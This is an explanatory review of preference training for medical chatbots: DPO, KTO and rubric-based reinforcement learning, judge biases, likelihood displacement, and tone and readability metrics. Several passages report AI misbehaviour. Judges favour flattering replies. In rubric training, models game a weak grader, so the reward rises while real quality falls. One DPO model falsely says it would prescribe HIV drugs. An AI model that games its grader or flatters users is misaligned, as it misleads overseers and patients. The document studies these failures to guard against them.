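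One study used medical criteria to build 2,000 preference pairs and trained Qwen3-8B on them. The model's HealthBench score rose from 41.5 to 45.3. Training on 35,000 general-purpose pairs with human labels gave 45.2, so the smaller set did about as well. However, each result comes from a single training run. The two judges were also the same model with different instructions, so if that model misses a difference in length, neither judge's score will reflect it.

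### Length bias and agreeable answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how much five superficial features influence judges: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. They wrote pairs that differed mainly in one feature, then compared the choices of reward models and model judges with those of people. The questions were general rather than medical.

Reward models preferred the padded version of a reply 60.1% of the time and the version with lists 89.5% of the time. Across all five features, their choices conflicted with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases. Disagreement was most common for jargon and vagueness, at over 50% each. In a medical chatbot, jargon would make advice hard to understand and vagueness would make it hard to act on.

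Some of this may come from small imbalances in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs that the reward models had learned from, when only one reply had lists, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one reply had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Reward models can exaggerate modest preferences like these. On the specially written pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and –0.12 with people's choices.

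As judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from 2024 or 2025, preferred the more flattering reply about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for human raters. However, the human raters were judging replies to strangers' questions, and people may be less neutral about their own health.

A developer can partly correct these biases with extra pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither reply had a particular flaw, added the flaw to the rejected reply and retrained the reward models. The models' disagreement with human raters fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. Disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models already favored flattery less often than people did and the new pairs moved them further from human preferences. Developers therefore have reason to measure a bias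 before adding pairs to correct it.

### Checks to run before training

Clinicians should first audit the chosen replies, because preference training makes the content of those replies more probable. Each chosen reply must be acceptable on its own, not just better than a dangerous one. If clinicians check 300 chosen replies at random and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 150 replies in a set of 15,000. If there are only 1,000 pairs, clinicians can read them all.

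An auditor has to check details as well as the general advice. Zhang and colleagues published an example in which someone with diabetes and high blood pressure asks which medicine to take. In the original Chinese, IIMedGPT's friendly reply wrongly lists eplerenone among the ACE inhibitors and ARBs, two common classes of blood pressure drug. The published English translation has enalapril instead, which is an ACE inhibitor, so readers of the translation won't see the mistake. This reply came from the finished model, not the training data, but a similar error in a chosen reply would be just as easy to miss.

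The next check is how often annotators agree. In *ClinAlign*, the three physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was a moderate 0.47. Lyu and colleagues used the majority vote, so a pair that split the physicians two to one counted as much as a unanimous one. A developer could instead give split pairs less weight.

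Agreement should also be calculated separately for warmth, wording, directiveness and certainty, since a high overall figure can hide guessing on one of them. Some disagreements reflect real differences in taste. In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues warn that the standard method assumes everyone shares the same preferences, which pulls the model towards the majority. If patients with less education consistently prefer a different reply, a majority vote would discard their preference.

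To check for length bias, the developer can train a simple classifier to predict which of two replies annotators chose, given only their word counts. It should score close to 50% on pairs left out of training. It would score 100% on the confounded set described earlier and about 50% on the better one. With 1,000 test pairs, chance can move the result by about 3 points either way, so 52% is no cause for concern but 70% is. The same test works for lists, exclamation marks, opening apologies and the identity of the model that wrote each reply. If a classifier scores well above 50% using any of these features, the developer can add pairs in which that feature loses, or remove some in which it wins.

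Finally, the test questions must stay out of the training data. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on replies to 3,000 HealthBench questions and held out another 2,000. The model's score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on the held-out questions showed no lasting improvement. Testing only on the training questions would have shown a gain of more than ten points that didn't carry over to new questions.

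The split between training and test messages has to happen before anyone rewrites the replies. One message about a missed tablet might produce six pairs, and if four go into training and two into the test, the model will be tested on a message it was trained on. Messages from the same patient should stay in the same set for the same reason. Savage and colleagues also kept a separate development set for choosing between versions of a model, so they used the test set only for the final comparison.

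## Choosing and running the training method

Once the preference pairs have been checked, a developer can choose a training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common first choice. A few steps of algebra show how DPO can make a good reply less likely while training appears to succeed.

### Where the DPO formula comes from

DPO starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for how people choose between two things. It assumes that each reply has a hidden score, its reward r. The probability that someone prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

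P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 1 point gives 73%. Adding 10 points to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, because the difference stays the same.

If developers knew the rewards, they could train the model to write high-reward replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with a penalty for leaving the reference model. For a reply y, the reward minus the penalty is:

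r(y) − β × log(p(y) / q(y))

Here p(y) is the probability that the model in training writes the reply, q(y) is the reference model's probability, and log is the natural logarithm. Beta (β) sets how heavily the model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. If a reply is now twice as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty is 0.69 × β. The goal of training is to maximize the average of this net value.

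In the best possible model, every reply to a given message has the same net value. If one reply had a higher net value than the rest, shifting a little probability towards it would raise the average, so the model could still improve. Call the shared value C. Then r(y) − β × log(p(y) / q(y)) = C, which rearranges to:

r(y) = β × log(p(y) / q(y)) + C

This is the substitution that removes the reward model, because it expresses the hidden reward in terms of probabilities that the language model already calculates. C is a problem on its own, since working it out would mean adding up every possible reply to the message. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and C is the same for both replies, so it cancels. What remains is called the margin:

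margin = β × (change for the chosen reply − change for the rejected reply)

Each "change" is the reply's log-probability under the model being trained minus its log-probability under the reference model. The model assigns probability σ(margin) to the annotator's choice. Training minimizes the DPO loss, −log σ(margin), which approaches 0 as the margin grows and rises steeply when the margin is negative.

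### What beta does

Suppose the reference model writes a kind reply 20% of the time and a curt one 80% of the time, and the kind reply's reward is 1 point higher. The equation above implies that the best model multiplies each original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The kind reply's probability rises to 40% with a β of 1, 65% with 0.5, and 99.98% with 0.1, so a small β lets a modest preference change the model almost completely.

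In DPO, beta determines how far a pair's probabilities must move to reach a given loss. For a loss of 0.1, the gap between the two log-probabilities has to widen by about 22.5 when beta is 0.1, but by only 4.5 when beta is 0.5. *Direct Preference Optimization* used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising.

### One update with numbers

The log-probability of a reply is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so it is usually a large negative number. If the reference model assigns −80 to the kind reply about antibiotics and green mucus and −60 to the technical one, the model being trained starts with the same values. The margin is therefore 0 before training, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69.

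After some training, the kind reply's log-probability is −78, up 2 from the reference model, and the technical reply's is −63, down 3. With a beta of 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. The kind reply is now about seven times as likely as it was, and the technical one is about a twentieth as likely. The technical reply is still more probable than the kind one because the DPO loss depends on changes from the reference model, not on which reply is more probable.

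Each update pushes the chosen reply's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, with a strength of β × σ(−margin). This strength is 0.050 at the start and 0.038 once the margin reaches 0.5, so this pair now has about a quarter less influence. Pairs that the model still gets wrong have more influence. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

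### When the good reply becomes less likely

Now suppose both replies have become less likely, with changes of −4 and −9.

| Change for chosen reply | Change for rejected reply | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| −4 | −9 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

The last two rows have the same loss, so a developer who watched only the loss couldn't tell that the kind reply in the last row is about 55 times less likely than it was before training.

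Preference training often lowers the probability of the preferred reply. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test data as well as on the training pairs. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to other kind, correct replies, but it can go to replies with the opposite meaning. When Razin and colleagues trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to answer "No" rather than "Never" to a statement, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most.

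"Unintentional Unalignment" reports the same problem in safety training. DPO was used to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the preference pairs, both replies were refusals, so the training made refusals in general less likely.

Medical pairs can easily be like this. For the patient who asks about taking two tablets, the chosen reply might be "Don't take two for now. Which medicine is it?" and the rejected one "Do not double the dose." Both give the right instruction. If training makes both less likely, some of the probability may go to replies that allow the double dose. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO has tended to harm maths and reasoning, where only a few replies are correct. A question about a missed tablet also has few correct answers about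 the dose, even though there are many ways to word the reply kindly. DPO made a model's diagnoses worse in an infertility study covered later.

Razin and colleagues traced displacement to pairs whose replies the model represents similarly. This complicates tone training, because the best pairs differ in only one property. However, the number of differing words predicted displacement poorly. A score based on the model's internal representations of the two replies predicted it much better, and a developer can calculate that score in one pass over the data. Pairs with a longer rejected reply tended to score worse.

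One remedy is to drop the pairs whose two replies are most similar. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar replies, and refusals rose. With tone data, this could discard most of the carefully matched pairs. The other remedy is to add a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term to the loss, which penalises the model when the chosen reply becomes less likely. This also prevented the fall in refusals, but raised them less than filtering did. It is probably the better first step for tone, if clinicians have checked the chosen replies.

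### How the methods compare

DPO is one of several options, and the choice depends largely on what data a developer has.

| Method | Data it needs | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | Good replies | Lowest | Bad replies that resemble the good ones also become more likely |
| DPO after SFT | Preference pairs | A few times that of SFT | Chosen replies become less likely |
| Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) | Single replies labelled good or bad | No new replies to generate | The labels may reflect the question as much as the reply |
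| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Comparisons to train the reward model, plus messages | Extra models, and new replies throughout training | Replies exploit the reward model's mistakes |
| Reinforcement learning with a rubric | Messages, each with a rubric | Several new replies per message, all needing a grade | Replies meet the criteria but get worse overall |

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) suits a clinic that has thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but no paired comparisons. It compares each reply's change in log-probability with the model's average drift from the reference model. Training pushes that change above the average for good replies and below it for bad ones. Kahneman and Tversky's research on how people weigh gains and losses inspired the formula.

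In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) split preference pairs into single labelled replies and found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters (adjustable weights). KTO still matched DPO after they removed up to 90% of the good examples. With a strong enough pretrained model, they could also skip SFT.

Those experiments used general data. In real ratings from a clinic, patients may give a thumbs-down mostly to replies about bad news, and the bad examples would then differ from the good ones in subject as well as tone. Split pairs don't have this problem because both replies in a matched pair answer the same message.

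### Reinforcement learning and physician rubrics

Reinforcement learning with a reward model is the most demanding option. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also needs a critic, an extra model that estimates how much reward to expect. Zhang and colleagues chose DPO for their Chinese medical chatbot partly because it is less demanding. They trained the chatbot on four A100 graphics processors (GPUs), and it outperformed Zhongjing, a Chinese medical model trained with RLHF. The two started from different base models, so this result doesn't show that DPO is the better method.

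Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a critic. For each message, the model writes a group of replies, often eight, and a grader scores them. GRPO then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If four replies score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so the first two become more likely and the last two less likely. If all the replies in a group score the same, the model learns nothing from that message.

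The grader can be a reward model, but much of the recent work on health uses a language model that scores replies against a physician's rubric. Suppose a rubric for the antibiotics question gives 5 points for naming shortness of breath as a reason to see a doctor, 3 for explaining that antibiotics don't work on colds, 2 for acknowledging the patient's discomfort and 5 for not recommending antibiotics. A reply that meets every criterion except acknowledging the discomfort earns 13 of the 15 points, a reward of 0.87.

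Writing rubrics takes a lot of physicians' time. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation, according to *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025). Because the rubrics are public, many researchers train on part of HealthBench and test on the rest.

*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, by having it grade its own replies to the easier HealthBench questions. The trained model scored higher than OpenAI's o3 on the hard questions. Some of that gain may come from learning what HealthBench rubrics tend to reward, since the training and test rubrics have the same style.

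*RubricsTree* (2026) limited training to criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as referring emergencies and handling uncertainty. It describes these criteria as unambiguous, but physicians who agree that a criterion matters can still disagree on whether a reply meets it. In Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis, physicians disagreed in about a quarter of the emergency referral cases.

Generating and grading eight replies per message takes a lot of compute. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) tested RuPI, a method that gives a model the rubric as extra information during training. RuPI did better than GRPO on HealthBench while generating an eighth as many replies per message.

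In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of how rubric training goes wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts, once with a weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models checked the grades.

With the weaker grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Early in training, all three panel members rejected 39% of the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. By the end, they rejected 65%. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still improving when training ended.

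A common error by the grader was to give full credit to a reply that met only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion required a reply to name both shortness of breath and symptoms lasting more than ten days as reasons to see a doctor, the grader might accept a reply that named only one.

The panel preferred replies from the model trained with the stronger grader to the original model's for 85.8% of prompts when it judged them against the rubrics, but it still preferred the original model's for 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubrics. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

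The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded replies for including particular content, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. On HealthBench the split was about 76% to 23%. A tone rubric that gave points for sympathetic sentences but deducted none for false reassurance would have the same weakness. These results come from one training run per set-up and were scored by model judges, but HealthBench showed the same pattern.

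### How much the choice of method matters

Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of DPO, and a developer can probably ignore most of them. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems five times with each of 20 variants, and found none significantly better than ordinary DPO.

The ranking of the main methods also depended on model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, the GRPO version got 58% of the problems right, SFT 54%, KTO 51% and DPO 49%. At 7 billion, DPO got 84%, KTO 80% and SFT 76%. On general reasoning tests outside the training task, the methods differed by less than one percentage point. None of these tests measured tone or medical advice, but the results are a good reason to try SFT and plain DPO on the actual model before anything more elaborate.

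### DPO on five medical tasks

Savage and colleagues made that comparison on medical tasks. Each cell below gives the scores before fine-tuning, after SFT and after DPO. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting urinary tract infections (F1) | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.97 → 0.97 |
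| Board exam questions (accuracy) | 7% → 28% → 36% | 22% → 33% → 40% |
| Summarising discharge notes (out of 5) | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.93 → 3.98 → 4.08 |
| Choosing a physician or medical assistant to reply (F1) | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.52 → 0.66 |
| Judging whether a message is urgent (F1) | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.87 → 0.85 |

DPO significantly improved on SFT in seven of the ten comparisons. The exceptions were both models on urinary tract infections and Mistral on urgency, which is the task closest to patient safety. For Mistral's choice of who should reply, the paper's abstract gives 0.52 after SFT, but its results section gives 0.58.

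GPT-4 wrote the chosen summaries and also did the grading, so it may have given higher scores partly for matching its own style. In the message-sorting task, the rejected answer was a label the physician hadn't picked, which adds little information beyond the correct label. The improvement there may come more from the extra training or the different loss than from new information.

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations while DPO teaches more complex patterns, but they didn't test this explanation. Training took little data and compute. They used at most 4,500 training examples per task and a single A100 GPU. For the infection task, 1,000 training steps took 20 minutes with SFT and 50 with DPO. For summaries, SFT took 50 minutes and DPO took 160.

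### A wider margin without more right answers

*MedLLM*, published in July 2026, shows why a growing margin is weak evidence that a model's medical answers have improved. The model has only 0.1 billion parameters. For each medical exam question, the chosen reply was the correct answer and the rejected reply was a wrong one. DPO widened the average margin, the gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers, from 0.10 to 0.54, so a right answer went from about 1.1 times as likely as a wrong one to 1.7 times. Average accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%.

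| Test | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 29.7% | 32.4% |
| PubMedQA | 57.9% | 58.2% |
| MedMCQA | 33.9% | 34.9% |
| MedQA | 26.6% | 28.1% |

Accuracy improves only when the right answer moves ahead of the wrong ones. Widening an existing lead doesn't help, and neither does a gain too small to close the gap. On MedQA, where guessing would score 25%, the model had little knowledge for DPO to bring out. Larger models have far more knowledge, so they may gain more, as the two in Savage and colleagues' study did on exam questions.

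### Settings and signs of over-training

The reference model should normally be the model after SFT. If clinicians or another model wrote the pairs, *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends first training the reference model on the chosen replies, so that it doesn't assign them very low probabilities. The other main settings are beta, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and the number of steps.

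*Direct Preference Optimization* used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and 64 pairs per update. Savage and colleagues tried rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ and betas of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on their development set. Testing all 12 combinations is manageable with a few thousand pairs. For tone, it seems sensible to start with a low learning rate and an SFT term, and to lower beta only if the tone barely changes.

One warning sign is a falling log-probability for the chosen replies, which training software can record separately from the loss. Another is a margin that keeps growing on held-out pairs after clinicians' ratings or scores on a medical test have stopped improving.

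Preference training can make a model less accurate at some tasks even when the chosen replies stay about as likely as before. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) reports this in a model trained on company financial filings with a loss that included an SFT term. More than 96% of the growth in the margin between chosen and rejected replies came from making the rejected replies less likely. The model's accuracy at pulling details out of a filing barely changed, but its accuracy at sorting questions into five categories fell by 30 percentage points.

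The sorting task required only a label, while the preferred answers in most of the training pairs were long and analytical. With only three tasks, Yuan couldn't establish that this mismatch caused the drop. Even so, a developer who trains a medical model on long, warm replies should check that it can still give a one-line answer about a dose or label a message as urgent.

The scoring method can also make a model seem less accurate than it is. Partway through Yuan's training, measured accuracy at extracting details fell to 62% because the scoring program required an exact match and the model had started writing section names differently. When the program accepted either form, the score was 99%. Training for tone changes wording by design, so someone should read a sample of the "wrong" answers before concluding that the model has lost medical knowledge.

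In rubric training, the training reward is a poor guide to when to stop. With the cheap grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the reward was still at or near its highest at the end of training, long after the panel's scores had peaked. They found a cheaper signal by measuring how much the model's replies changed when it could see the rubric. The panel's scores usually peaked within 100 steps of the point where that difference stopped shrinking. A simpler precaution is to save a copy of the model every 25 or 50 steps and test each one on medical questions not used in training.

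## How far training has changed tone and readability

Preference training has made replies about health friendlier, plainer and less pushy, but often only modestly. In some experiments, a good prompt did nearly as well or better. The most direct evidence comes from two studies, one on answers for dementia carers and one on replies to frightened patients. Both scored tone automatically, so their results depend heavily on what the scoring can detect.

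### Friendlier answers for dementia carers

In *Empathy by Design*, Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025) used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to improve how three open models answer people who care for someone with dementia. They took 1,000 questions from caregiving sources, such as how to tell someone compassionately that they have Alzheimer's disease. For each question, they instructed an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1 8B to write both the preferred and the rejected reply.

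| | Rejected reply | Chosen reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Complex but accurate | Simple but accurate |
| Medicines and supplements | Prescribe them | Don't prescribe them |
| Tone | Rude and cold | Friendly and sympathetic |
| Length | 200 tokens | 100 tokens |

The pairs are confounded by length, since a model could identify the chosen reply in nearly all of them just by preferring the shorter one. The instructions also called for both replies to be accurate, so they would not make the chosen reply more accurate than the rejected one.

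Umucu and colleagues trained the models with low-rank adaptation, then tested them on 500 other questions. Language models wrote these questions and their reference answers from peer-reviewed caregiving material. The table shows each model's scores before and after training. A lower reading grade means easier text, and the other scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Reading grade | Judged empathy | Formality | Judged correctness |
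|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7 → 12.0 | 0.696 → 0.725 | 0.878 → 0.887 | 0.730 → 0.782 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 10.4 → 9.3 | 0.522 → 0.720 | 0.918 → 0.976 | 0.522 → 0.720 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9 → 9.3 | 0.707 → 0.756 | 0.964 → 0.856 | 0.706 → 0.755 |

After training, all three models' replies were easier to read and scored higher for empathy, but the gains were uneven. Llama's replies were still at a 12th-grade reading level, compared with the recommended 6th-grade level, and its empathy score rose by only 0.03. DeepSeek's empathy score rose by 0.20, from a much lower start.

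The paper's text doesn't always match its tables. Umucu and colleagues write that Llama's empathy score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, more than four times the gain in the table. They also write that formality increased across the models, but Mistral's fell by 0.11. In the abstract, they mention better results than Google's medical dialogue systems, but no Google system appears in the results tables.

The empathy and correctness columns also look suspiciously alike. DeepSeek has identical scores in both, before and after training, and Mistral's differ by 0.001. Somebody may have copied numbers into the wrong table, or the judge may have scored the two qualities almost identically. The empathy results for these two models need checking against the original data.

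Two other measures of factual agreement also rose. One used a classifier to estimate whether each reply followed from the reference answer, and the other used a language model to score how well the facts matched. The preference pairs weren't designed to teach accuracy, so the scores probably rose because shorter, simpler replies contain fewer claims that the reference answer doesn't support. A reply can also score lower for including a true and useful fact that the reference answer leaves out.

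No clinician or carer rated the replies, and no one counted how often the models recommended a medicine or supplement, although discouraging this was one of the four differences built into every preference pair. The published scores therefore can't show whether a model became friendlier while recommending just as many supplements.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement required training. The example training format includes an instruction to open with a compassionate sentence and then explain things simply. Umucu and colleagues don't report how the untrained models did with that instruction alone. They write that DPO beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but don't give the SFT scores.

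### What a reading grade can detect

The reading grades come from the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The earlier example, "Ibuprofen is fine for most people with back pain, but not if you have kidney disease or have had a stomach ulcer," has 22 words and 30 syllables, or 1.36 syllables per word. Its grade is 8.58 + 16.09 − 15.59, or 9.1. There are two easy ways to lower it.

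| Version | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original sentence | 22 | 1.36 | 9.1 |
| "Ibuprofen is fine for back pain." | 6 | 1.50 | 4.5 |
| "Ibuprofen is fine for most people with back pain. Don't take it if you have kidney disease or have had a stomach ulcer." | 11.5 | 1.35 | 4.8 |

The second version gets the best readability grade because it omits the warning, so a developer who looked only at the grade would choose it even though it is dangerous. The third version keeps the warning and scores almost as well because it splits the sentence in two.

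The formula also doesn't measure whether readers know a word. "Hold your statin if your urine goes dark" has a grade of 2.3, but in medical jargon "hold" means "stop taking for now", and a patient could easily take it to mean the opposite. Its grades for very short texts are also erratic. "Call an ambulance immediately" has a grade of 15.5, while "Call an ambulance now" has a grade of 3.7. The formula is more useful for comparing averages over hundreds of replies, as Umucu and colleagues did, than for judging a single reply.

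Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, measured readability by grade level and by counting medical terms, using a list of 2,058 words from a Harvard medical dictionary. They then used reinforcement learning to reward replies for being close to a grade 6 reading level and using fewer medical terms, and to penalize trivial replies. The reward didn't include accuracy, which they measured separately by having another model answer multiple-choice questions using only the information in each reply.

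Compared with only asking for plain language in the prompt, training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on requests for advice from 73.0% to 64.8% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 69.8% to 75.5%. Medical terms in Llama's answers to these requests fell from 2.7% of words to 1.4%. In one published example, the trained Llama model named statins as a cholesterol drug but grouped the other types together without naming them. The prompt alone had lowered Qwen's replies to a grade 3.6 reading level, well below the target, and training raised them to grade 5.3, which may have left more room for useful detail.

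A formula supplied the reward and nobody compared replies, so this was not preference training. But the same thing could happen if annotators or a model judge always preferred the simpler reply. *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* (2024), which used reinforcement learning to simplify scientific writing, also reports that training needs an explicit guard against shortening sentences too much, because doing so can change their meaning.

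### What empathy and formality scores can detect

Umucu and colleagues measured empathy with a model judge, which they told to look for replies that acknowledge the user's feelings and show understanding. The judge can detect a complete lack of sympathy, but it may give a good score for a stock opening sentence alone. One of their chosen replies begins "I totally get it", and a model that learned to start every reply this way could score well without addressing the carer's situation any more closely. A later section covers how closely such judges agree with people, which matters even more when measuring whether warmth reduces accuracy.

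The politeness score comes from a classifier that distinguishes formal from informal English. Formality and politeness often go together in business letters, but much less so in medical advice. "Purulent discharge is not an indication for antibiotics" is formal and cold, while "I totally get it" is informal and friendly. Mistral's lower formality score could therefore mean either that training worked or that the replies became sloppy.

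Another option is to measure how the listener reacts. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play a carer talking to a person with dementia, whom a second model simulated. Each time the carer spoke, a set of rules rated the simulated patient's distress and resistance from 0 to 3, with crying or covering the ears counting as the highest distress. The carer model earned a reward when the ratings fell, such as 2 for a drop from 3 to 1. A separate judge deducted points for elderspeak, the baby talk that people sometimes use with older adults, which might pass for warmth on a simpler test.

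A model judge's average rating of the quality of care rose from 0.47 for the untrained model to 0.57 with SFT and 0.82 with the full method. GPT-5.4, which got only a prompt, scored 0.66. Six carers and four experts in the field also compared conversations and preferred the trained model's to those of the alternatives. *Empathy by Design* lacks this check. However, the model learned what calms a simulated patient, and real patients may react differently. It also learned to speak to people with dementia, which is a different task from advising their carers.

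### Comforting frightened patients

Tsai and Chen used far more data, about 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors on a health website. They used Llama 3.1 to make the doctors' replies sound more empathetic in roughly 60,000 of them. They also used GPT-4o mini to rewrite both sides of about 50,000 exchanges, so that the patient expressed fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust and the doctor soothed that emotion. They then compared SFT, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) on this second set, using a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B.

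The test used about 7,000 exchanges from a different website, rewritten in the same way. EmoLLaMA, a model specialised in recognising emotion, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for empathy, comfort and reassurance. To check whether the replies kept their medical content, Tsai and Chen measured their word overlap with the doctors' original answers, using two standard measures, BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1.

| Version of the model | Mean emotion score | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-1 |
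|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.54 | 12.8 | 0.17 |
| Untrained, with a prompt asking for emotional replies | 0.64 | 12.3 | 0.17 |
| SFT | 0.64 | 27.3 | 0.21 |
| KTO | 0.63 | 27.5 | 0.21 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 23.8 | 0.18 |

The DPO model gave the most comforting replies, but the prompt alone produced 0.10 of the 0.13-point improvement. The SFT and KTO models did no better on emotion than the prompt alone. Their replies shared more words with the doctors' answers than the DPO model's did, and all three models' replies shared more than the untrained model's.

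DPO's lower overlap makes sense because the rejected replies were the real doctors' answers, which contained the medical content. DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, so the two effects partly cancelled out for facts that appeared in both replies, but not for the comforting phrases. SFT had no rejected replies, so it made both the facts and the comforting phrases in the rewrite more likely.

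This can't be the whole explanation, because KTO also used the doctors' answers as bad examples and its overlap didn't fall. But KTO's results were almost the same as SFT's on every measure, so the bad examples may have had little effect on it in this experiment. DPO directly compares the two answers to each question, which differed most in how much comfort they offered.

In one pair of sample replies, the DPO model gave less specific advice than the SFT model. A patient who had stopped taking the antidepressant Cymbalta now had burning, tingling feet, and asked whether a test could show if the nerves were dead or just damaged, and whether they could recover. The SFT model suggested that the cause was nerve damage from a compressed nerve, and proposed a neurologist, an MRI scan and two possible drugs. The DPO model offered sympathy, an appointment and unspecified "potential treatments", but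 answered neither question.

Another patient was terrified of having caught HIV after a condom broke, despite several negative tests over the past three months. The DPO model said it would prescribe antiretroviral drugs to reduce the risk. A chatbot can't prescribe drugs, and these would have been useless because drugs to prevent HIV after exposure have to be started within about 72 hours. The model also said that the symptoms could be related to the exposure, which was unlikely to reassure the patient.

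The other two replies were also poor. The SFT model's reply included the self-contradictory claim that not everyone with HIV will develop HIV. The KTO model's reply gave a skin infection as the cause and left out HIV testing. None of the replies mentioned that modern HIV tests are normally conclusive by three months, which would have been accurate and reassuring. A larger model would probably do better, but the automatic scores might not reveal these mistakes in any model.

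### What word overlap can detect

BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of words in a reply that also appear in the reference answer, with a penalty if the reply is too short. ROUGE-1 also compares single words but accounts for how much of the reference the reply covers. Neither measures whether the advice is right. If the doctor's reference answer is "Don't take two tablets tonight" and the model writes "Take two tablets tonight", every word in the model's reply appears in the doctor's. "Skip the missed dose" shares no words with the doctor's answer but might be good advice.

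Length also affects the scores. Doctors often reply briefly online, so a model's long reply contains many words that the doctor didn't use, which lowers its BLEU-1 score. Shorter replies may therefore explain some of the rise in BLEU-1 from 12.8 to 27.3 after SFT, especially as ROUGE-1 rose by only 0.04. The DPO model's reply about HIV was almost twice as long as the SFT model's, so length may also explain some of DPO's lower score.

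Seegmiller and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and found that even good replies can have little in common. Low overlap with a single doctor's reply is therefore weak evidence that a reply is bad. Tsai and Chen's results suggest that SFT and KTO stayed closer to the doctors' wording than DPO did, but a clinician would have to judge whether they also preserved more of the medical content.

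Tsai and Chen also used a second model, Qwen2.5, to pick the most knowledgeable and the most reassuring replies. It more often picked replies from models that had first had SFT on the 60,000 empathetic rewrites. EmoLLaMA, however, scored the DPO model slightly lower with this extra stage (0.65 compared with 0.67), so the two automatic evaluations of emotion conflicted on whether it helped.

### Whether training makes replies less directive

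The clearest measurements of directiveness come from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit such as heavy drinking. When a client resists, the counsellor should acknowledge the client's view without dropping the subject. Arguing, warning and giving advice without permission count as mistakes.

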